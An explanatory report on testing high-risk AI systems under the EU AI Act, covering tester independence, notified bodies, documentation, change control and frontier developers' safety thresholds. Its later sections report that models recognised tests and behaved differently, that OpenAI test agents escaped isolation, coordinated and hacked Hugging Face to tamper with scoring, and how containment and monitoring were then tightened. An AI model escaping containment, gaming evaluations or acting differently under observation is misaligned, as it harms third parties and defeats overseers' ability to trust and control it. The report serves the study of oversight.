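| The developers | Faults they can imagine, which they can repair at once | Their blind spots and their interest in passing |
| A separate team in the same company | The developers' blind spots, and training on the test cases | Pressure from managers, and limits that are too loose |
| An outside tester whom the provider pays | Pressure from managers on their own staff | A narrow assignment, and fear of losing the client |
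| A body with a public mandate | The provider's control over the assignment | Shortage of staff, and the public body's own interests |

Testing by a separate team helps little if the criteria are wrong. The engineers who verified SMIRK's pedestrian detector hadn't developed it, but they still approved a filter that often rejected the construction worker, because the results met the project's limits.

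The word "external" can also be misleading. In late 2025, the European standards body CEN released a draft of the quality management standard EN 18286 for comment. Under the draft's definitions, an audit that an outside firm conducts on the provider's behalf is an internal audit. Who set the task, who pays and who may publish the result are more useful guides to a tester's independence.

Who controls publication of the results can matter as much as who runs the test. An independent laboratory measured the bias in the British police database, but the data protection regulator learned of it more than a year after police chiefs did.

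### Which systems need a notified body

Before release, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some assessments involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this work.

Under Article 43 in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, providers assess their own systems without a notified body in most of the sensitive areas in Annex III. This would apply to the providers of both the screening program and the emergency-call system.

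Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, have stricter rules. Their providers may assess the systems themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must do the assessment. EN 18286 covers only quality management, so providers would currently need a notified body. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

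For regulated products such as medical devices, the law governing the product determines the procedure. The 2026 amendment clarified that manufacturers don't have to use a notified body just because a product contains a high-risk AI component. If the product law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they may still do so if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

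Notified bodies work mainly from documents. The procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* lets them demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy them, they must "directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". The only tests the Act describes as "adequate" are those of a notified body, and the annex doesn't define the word. Notified bodies can get full access to the test data where they need it, but they can access the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

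A provider remains responsible for testing it outsources, as Schuett concluded. If the hired firm tests badly, the authorities can still penalise the provider, which can at most try to recover its loss from the firm. The adopted Article 47 supports this view, because a provider assumes responsibility for compliance when it draws up the declaration of conformity.

### What the plan and the report should contain

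An outsider needs the same system, cases and settings to repeat a test, and must also know the provider's reasons in order to dispute it. The documentation rules in the European Commission's *Annex IV* cover much of this information, but not all of it.

| Item | Why an outsider needs it | Required by Annex IV? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, and the controls under comparison | To see whether the result could have changed the choice | Not expressly |
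| Version of the system and its software | To test the same thing | Yes |
| Source and coverage of the test cases | To look for missing conditions and groups | Main characteristics only |
| Metrics, and why they are appropriate | To dispute whether they measure the harm | Yes |
| Acceptance criteria, and when the provider set them | To rule out a later choice | Not expressly |
| Order of cases, set-up and settings | To repeat the run | Only as part of the "testing procedures" |
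| Result for each case | To recount with another metric or threshold | Test logs |
| Excluded cases and abandoned runs | To detect selective reporting | Not expressly |
| Date and signature of the person responsible | To know who answers for the test | Yes |

Annex IV requires "all test reports", so a provider that files only reports of successful tests breaks the rule. But the annex doesn't expressly require a report on a run that the provider stopped halfway because the results looked bad. It also requires dates on logs and reports but not on the test plan, even though the plan's date shows whether the provider set the criteria before testing.

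The plan should state the order of cases because it can change the results. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the international series on software testing, defines a test procedure as a sequence of test cases in the order they are run, and the steps for setting up and finishing. The draft of EN 18286 adopts this definition. In the emergency-call test, a dispatcher who hears the urgent calls after 40 false alarms may do worse than one who hears them first. An outsider who repeated the test with the calls in a different order could get a different result and wrongly conclude that the provider had cheated.

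The draft also distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which also checks that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. SMIRK's engineers verified that the car started to brake, but a car could meet that criterion and still hit a pedestrian at almost full speed, so the criterion would fail validation. A report should therefore justify the criteria as well as record that the system met them.

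Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's request requires EN 18286 to cover test procedures before, during and after development, including how often the provider carries them out. A provider that follows such a schedule will at least have test results from when it could still change the design.

### A mapping of legal requirements to checks and tests

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to turn the Act's requirements into concrete activities. They divided the obligations into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements and assigned 66 activities to them. Each activity is either a test of the system's behaviour or a process check, such as confirming that someone has documented a decision. They also classified the activities by whether they concern the data, the model,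 the provider's processes or the final product.

Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests, and several of those amount to checking that a test took place. The "red teaming" activity, for example, is to examine whether the provider has testers attack the system to find weaknesses.

The table for human oversight lists seven activities, all process checks. For example, an assessor confirms that an operator can take control of the system and that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions. No activity measures how many of the system's errors people catch, so a control room could pass all seven even if its dispatchers missed most of them.

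The table for Article 9 has nine activities and one test, for anomalies and new hazards after release. It contains no test for choosing between risk controls, although the Act lists that aim first. Tests elsewhere in the mapping, such as stress tests and fairness metrics, could help with the choice. Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as a starting point that others can extend, but a provider that treated it as a complete checklist could finish every item without comparing two controls.

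The mapping was applied to a system under study at Scania, a Swedish vehicle manufacturer. The system monitors messages between a vehicle's electronic components and flags possible cyberattacks. The developers evaluated early models under heavy simulated traffic and tested the system with artificial attacks, including manipulated time signals. When a detection is uncertain, a person must verify the alert.

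The case study gives no detection rates or acceptance criteria, and it mixes completed work with plans and instructions. It is a useful example of how to organise evidence, but it can't show how well the system or its human reviewers work. Scania could test the reviewers by mixing recorded attacks into the uncertain alerts and counting how many the engineers recognise.

### When a change voids earlier results

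A test result describes one version of a system, tested with certain users under certain conditions. After a change, the provider should ask which parts of the system and its use the change could have affected.

| Change | What still holds | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New alarm threshold | The stored score for each call | The new threshold on fresh calls, and dispatchers with the new number of alarms |
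| Retraining | Nothing about the model's error rates | The model, and every control that relies on its scores |
| New user group | Results for the earlier groups | The new group, and the overall rate with the new proportions |
| Replaced component, such as the speech recogniser | Results for parts that don't depend on its output | The component, and everything that depends on its output |

After retraining, the provider can reuse old test cases only if the new training data did not include them. Some cases should also be new, because developers who have seen the old failures tend to fix those in particular.

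The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Planned retraining may not count, but the error rates measured before it still don't describe the new model.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a program to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, this is likely to be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether a modification is substantial if the retailer uses the program for all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's own settings, or if the vendor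 replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

Whatever their legal status, all four changes call for new tests. Lowering the cut-off may do harm even though more people reach the shortlist, because recruiters with twice as many applications may read each one less carefully. Retraining can make the system perform better for some demographic groups and worse for others, even if average performance stays the same.

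A change to one system can also invalidate the test results of another system that has not itself changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, one hospital system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set its alarm for deterioration on the ward. Patients with a low estimated risk get a less sensitive alarm. The provider of the first system then releases an update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients.

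Suppose the update moves 100 patients from high to low risk, and ten of them later deteriorate. If the sensitive alarm would have caught nine of the ten and the less sensitive one catches six, three more patients go unnoticed. Each provider could still truthfully report that its own system passed its tests. The hospital is best placed to find the problem, by running both systems on past patients' records before accepting the update.

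### Planned changes in the EU and the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for changes in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and how they could affect the device's benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

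Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The definition also exempts other changes foreseen in the initial assessment. Annex IV requires the provider to describe how the system will remain compliant and to include test reports on the planned changes.

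Although future models can't be tested yet, the provider can test the method that will produce them. The provider of the screening program could train one version on applications up to 2023, another up to 2024 and a third up to 2025, and test each on the following year's applications. If one of the three treats applicants with employment gaps much worse than the others do, the method isn't reliable enough for automatic updates.

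The main difference from the US is who approves the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device reaches patients. Under the AI Act, a notified body decides whether a change to a system it has certified needs a new assessment, but most providers in the Annex III areas decide this themselves. Schnurr points out that they also choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider could therefore write that it will "retrain the system to improve performance" and later treat almost any new version as planned.

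Authorities could prevent this by accepting a change as planned only if the plan included a test and a limit for it. For the emergency-call system, the plan might allow retraining every three months, provided that each version shows a miss rate below 4% on about 2,200 new urgent calls. Even then, the chance of wrongly passing at least one version grows with the number of tests. If all 12 versions over three years had a miss rate of exactly 4%, and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would again be 46%.

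### The case for mandatory outside testing

Providers have an interest in passing their own tests, and outsiders have found serious problems that weren't apparent from providers' figures. For example, university researchers found that Epic's sepsis model performed far worse than the company had reported. The strongest reason to make outside testing mandatory is that the providers who most need it are probably the least likely to hire an outside tester.

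Approval by an outside organisation is a weaker protection than testing by one. In the 2025 study of AI medical devices, most of the recalled devices had the US regulator's authorisation but no record of clinical validation. A rule that only required another organisation to sign the provider's documents could raise costs without adding much evidence.

The cost is easier to justify for widely used systems. Suppose an outside test costs €150,000 and has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a flaw that would raise the emergency-call system's miss rate from 5% to 10%. In one control room with 10,000 urgent calls a year, that flaw would cause about 25 serious harms annually. At €200,000 per harm, the test's expected benefit in the first year is €50,000, which is less than its cost. If 20 control rooms of that size use the system, the expected benefit is €1 million.

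Europe may not have enough testers for a general requirement. When the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it reported delays in designating conformity assessment bodies. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites the late establishment of national assessment frameworks as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected. It lets existing notified bodies for regulated products assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months while they apply for designation under the Act.

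These reports describe administrative delays, so they don't show how many testers Europe will need. But demand would continue after the first round of certification, because certificates in the Annex III areas last at most four years. If 1,000 systems needed certificates and notified bodies could handle 300 a year, renewals alone would eventually account for 250 of those 300.

The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III areas, but it must consider the bodies' capacity and how well self-assessment has worked. It could start with systems whose errors can kill or that affect very large numbers of people. For other systems, an outsider could review the test plan and run a small set of new cases. Just reading the documents closely can reveal errors, such as SMIRK's test limit, which was three times as loose as the requirement.

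The tester's dependence on its client is harder to remove. Article 31 requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and forbids consultancy that would conflict with this. A provider may not apply to two notified bodies at once, and a body that refuses a certificate must inform the others. These rules make it harder to shop for a lenient assessor. But the provider still chooses the notified body and normally pays it, so a body known for strictness may lose business to the others.

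An authority could weaken that incentive by assigning testers at random and paying them from a fund that all providers pay into. It could also keep some test cases secret and run them on a sample of certified systems each year. If systems certified by one notified body failed these checks much more often than the rest, the authority would have reason to investigate that body as well as the providers.

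## Systems built on general-purpose AI models

As a last resort, a notified body can ask a provider for access to its trained model. Many providers couldn't grant this, because another company owns the model and lets them use it only over the internet. For example, a firm that sells a screening program may send each job application to a large language model with instructions to score it, then show the score to a recruiter.

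The developer of a general-purpose AI model designs it for many tasks, from writing code to summarising letters, and may never have tested it on job applications. A firm that builds the model into a program that screens applicants is still the provider of the high-risk system and must comply with Article 9.

The model's answers vary with wording. Yorke's experiment showed this for the instructions a provider writes, but in a screening program the applicants also write part of the input. If one applicant writes "parental leave" and another writes "career break", the program may score them differently although both spent two years at home with a child. The model's developer can also update the model, so a provider that has changed nothing may be selling a different system from the one it tested.

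### Questions that a recruitment provider can't answer alone

Researchers in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo examined this situation in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The questions are for providers whose recruitment systems use another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. For the screening program, the work on four of the Article 9 questions might divide like this:

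| Question | What the provider can do alone | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| What risks does the other company's model bring, including bias and updates? | Compare the scores of applications that differ in one detail | Known limitations, and notice of updates |
| Which design changes did the provider consider? | Try other instructions or another model | Whether retraining the model could remove the fault |
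| Which controls did it compare, and why did it choose this one? | Test each control on the same applications | A version that stays the same during the comparison |
| Will the metrics and thresholds remain appropriate in use? | Rerun stored applications regularly | What changed in each new version |

The Act gives providers only limited help in getting this information. Developers of general-purpose models must document the model and its training in detail, including the reasons for key design choices, but this documentation is for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Providers who build on the model receive a shorter, high-level version, and developers can withhold trade secrets. Article 25(4) leaves the rest to a written agreement between the two companies. The AI Office may recommend model terms for it, but had not published any when the study appeared. A small software firm probably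 has to accept the developer's terms, though a large bank may be able to negotiate.

Missing information about a model's training is less of a problem when choosing a risk control than when relying on it later. A provider can compare two sets of instructions, a filter and another model by their outputs alone. Replacing the model may be the only major design change available to a provider that can't retrain it. Since Article 9(5) puts design changes first, a test for choosing controls should include at least one other model.

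But today's outputs are weak evidence about next month's version. The provider should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of updates. It should also check for changes itself, for example by rerunning 500 stored applications every week. If 2.78% of answers differ between identical runs, as Yorke found, about 14 of the 500 would change by chance. If 40 change, the developer has very probably altered something, and the provider needs to test again. Yorke's figure comes from a different task, so the provider would have to measure its own baseline first.

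### Capability thresholds and the ASL-3 decision

Developers of the most advanced models also use tests to choose safeguards, but mainly against catastrophic harms. They set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could do severe damage, for instance by giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. They then test a new model and apply stronger protections if it reaches the threshold or if the tests can't rule that out.

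This is a selecting test, because the result changes which protections the developer uses. However, the result only triggers a package that the developer has already specified, and doesn't compare one protection with another. Other tests have to show that the package works.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than its earlier models had. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy required stronger protections unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold for them. Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3.

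The protections included classifiers that checked the model's inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights against theft. Anthropic accepted that the classifiers might occasionally block legitimate questions, and said that it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

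The provider of a program that screens job applicants can't use the model developer's safety level as evidence that its own system is acceptable, because a model could answer every question about weapons safely and still mark down applicants with gaps in their employment history.

### Company frameworks and the EU code of practice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI doesn't release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and for a "Critical" model it also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the 2025 version, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

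The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, and those that don't follow it must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit the code and a Californian law on frontier AI.

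The Act therefore requires these developers to have a safety framework, but OpenAI's thresholds remain voluntary commitments, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The company also judges when a model has reached them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. Safety experts then asked whether OpenAI had already passed its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under its framework, the company is to halt further development at that threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

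On 7 August, OpenAI determined that a different model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company applied its strictest safeguards to Astra, kept many of the model's training and evaluation jobs paused until they met the new requirements, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also announced plans to revise the Preparedness Framework.

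### "Not ruled out, therefore protect"

Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 and OpenAI's on Astra rest on the same argument:

1. Without stronger protections, a model above the threshold could cause very severe harm.
2. Tests have not shown that this model is clearly below the threshold.
3. The protections cost less than the harm they can be expected to prevent.
4. The developer should therefore apply the protections.

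If the protections cost C and would prevent harm worth H from a model above the threshold, they are worthwhile when the probability that the model is above it exceeds C/H. If they cost €20 million and would prevent €10 billion of harm, any probability above 0.2% is enough, and the developer needn't wait for better tests. If they would prevent only €40 million of harm, the probability would have to exceed 50%, and merely failing to rule out the capability would be a poor reason to apply them.

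OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and it reports "great cost and delays" to its research from the stricter security.

If developers had to protect a model only after proving it dangerous, they would have a reason to test little. Under the cautious rule, gaps in the tests count against them, but once the protections are in place, they have less reason to finish the tests. Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025) that in December 2025 OpenAI was already assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk. If a developer treats every new model this way, testing for that level no longer affects which protections it applies.

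One objection is that no finite test can completely rule out a capability, so the same argument would seem to require the next level of protection, and then the one after that. Anthropic avoided this by ruling out the need for protections stronger than ASL-3. The argument is therefore usable only if tests can rule out the need for higher levels with reasonable confidence.

A provider of a high-risk system can use the same precautionary argument to justify controls that are cheap and easy to reverse. If tests don't settle whether the emergency-call system misses whispering callers, the provider can send all quiet calls straight to a dispatcher in the meantime. The argument is much weaker for withholding the system, because that could leave callers with dispatchers who miss more urgent calls than the system does. Such a precaution should be temporary, since only a comparison with other measures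 can show that it is the "most appropriate and targeted" one.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers can use a test to rule out dangerous behaviour only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. If the model detects the test and behaves differently, the results are not valid.

In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests were variations on three extreme scenarios in which a model had the opportunity to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime. In many cases the model said that it was probably being tested, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognised tests without saying so.

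By June 2026, the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 appeared largely to distinguish tests from real use, according to the model's system card, the report Anthropic publishes with each release. Anthropic had so far found that this had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

A low average rate of bad behaviour in testing is weak evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model detects signs of a test in most scenarios. Suppose a model mentions a possible test in 90 of 100 scenarios and breaks the rules in three. If all three are among the other ten, its rate in real use could be 30% instead of 3%. A developer should therefore report results separately for scenarios where the model mentions a test and scenarios where it does not. Even that may not be enough, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

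A better remedy is to make the test cases the same as real ones. Before letting staff use a new model for ordinary work, OpenAI replays records of earlier work with its coding assistant and observes what the new model does, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This is easy for many high-risk systems. A recording of a real emergency call contains the same words as the call itself, and in silent running the test cases are the real calls. Rare and extreme behaviour is harder to test this way, because real records contain few of the situations that might provoke it.

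### Tests that cause harm

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran the test without the filters that normally block such activity, to measure the most the models could do. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to obtain solutions to the test.

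METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone on its own task, had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring.

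Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it on its own systems. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking the platform, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The test itself may have contributed. According to a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the full report estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. An agent that can't succeed by the permitted route has more reason to look for another. Removing unsolvable tasks would be a simple precaution and would also make the scores more meaningful.

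A safe test may miss some of what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that company policies commonly state an intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities. To avoid underestimating them, a developer may have to switch off the safeguards that will protect people after release. The test then needs separate controls strong enough for a capability that nobody has measured yet.

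Incidents during tests are also evidence about the models. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", citing recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

### The containment that followed

OpenAI tightened its controls in several steps, and by August it had introduced stronger isolation and wider monitoring. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they confirmed within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

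On 20 September, a research model in training again gained limited internet access. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

In November, OpenAI set out a revised system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier models now train without internet access, behind several layers of isolation, and its strongest models are used to continually try to break through these layers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. OpenAI also wants a structured safety argument before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as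 an aspiration.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops the output if the system itself fails. This alone would have helped little in September, when most of the delay came before anyone decided to stop the job. Jobs now stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which is a more useful change.

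Containing an agent during a test makes the test less realistic. A test without internet access can't show how the agent treats real websites, and imitation websites may make it easier for the agent to recognise that it is being tested. A developer may therefore have to accept this at first and give the agent more access only as evidence accumulates.

Providers of ordinary high-risk systems face a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose a provider tests a screening program that can send emails on 1,000 old applications. If the program is still connected to the real mail server, it may send rejections to hundreds of people who applied years ago. The provider should connect the program to a dummy server and remove its access to live accounts. Before the test, the provider should also try to send a message from the program's setup to check that nothing gets out.

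### What outside evaluators may see and publish

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much an outside evaluator's findings depend on the terms of access. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could redact the report. In a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

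Commenters on the LessWrong forum objected that the investigation was too small and too narrow to count as independent. The investigators could not query the model responsible for most of the activity, and for much of the analysis they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. The objections are fair, and the investigators disclosed these limits themselves. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards are now sufficient, because that question was outside the agreed scope.

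Outside organizations also test new models when nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI has third parties test its most capable models before release, according to 日本時事新聞. Anthropic cites external testing by METR in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Redactions do limited damage if evaluators are always allowed to say whether the missing material affects their conclusions, as METR did in August. Readers have more difficulty allowing for restrictions on scope, because they can't tell what an evaluator would have found by asking a different question.

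METR wants outside investigators to have deeper access after incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For example, investigators could search the training data for similar incidents, or have parts of the data removed to see how the model's behaviour changes. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release.

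Evaluators with such access could also help the provider of a screening program. If the model was trained on the provider's test applications, the test results may overstate the program's performance, and the provider can't check this from outside. An evaluator working at the developer could search the training data for the applications and report only whether they were there, keeping the rest of the data secret. The developer would first have to agree to include such searches in the evaluator's scope.
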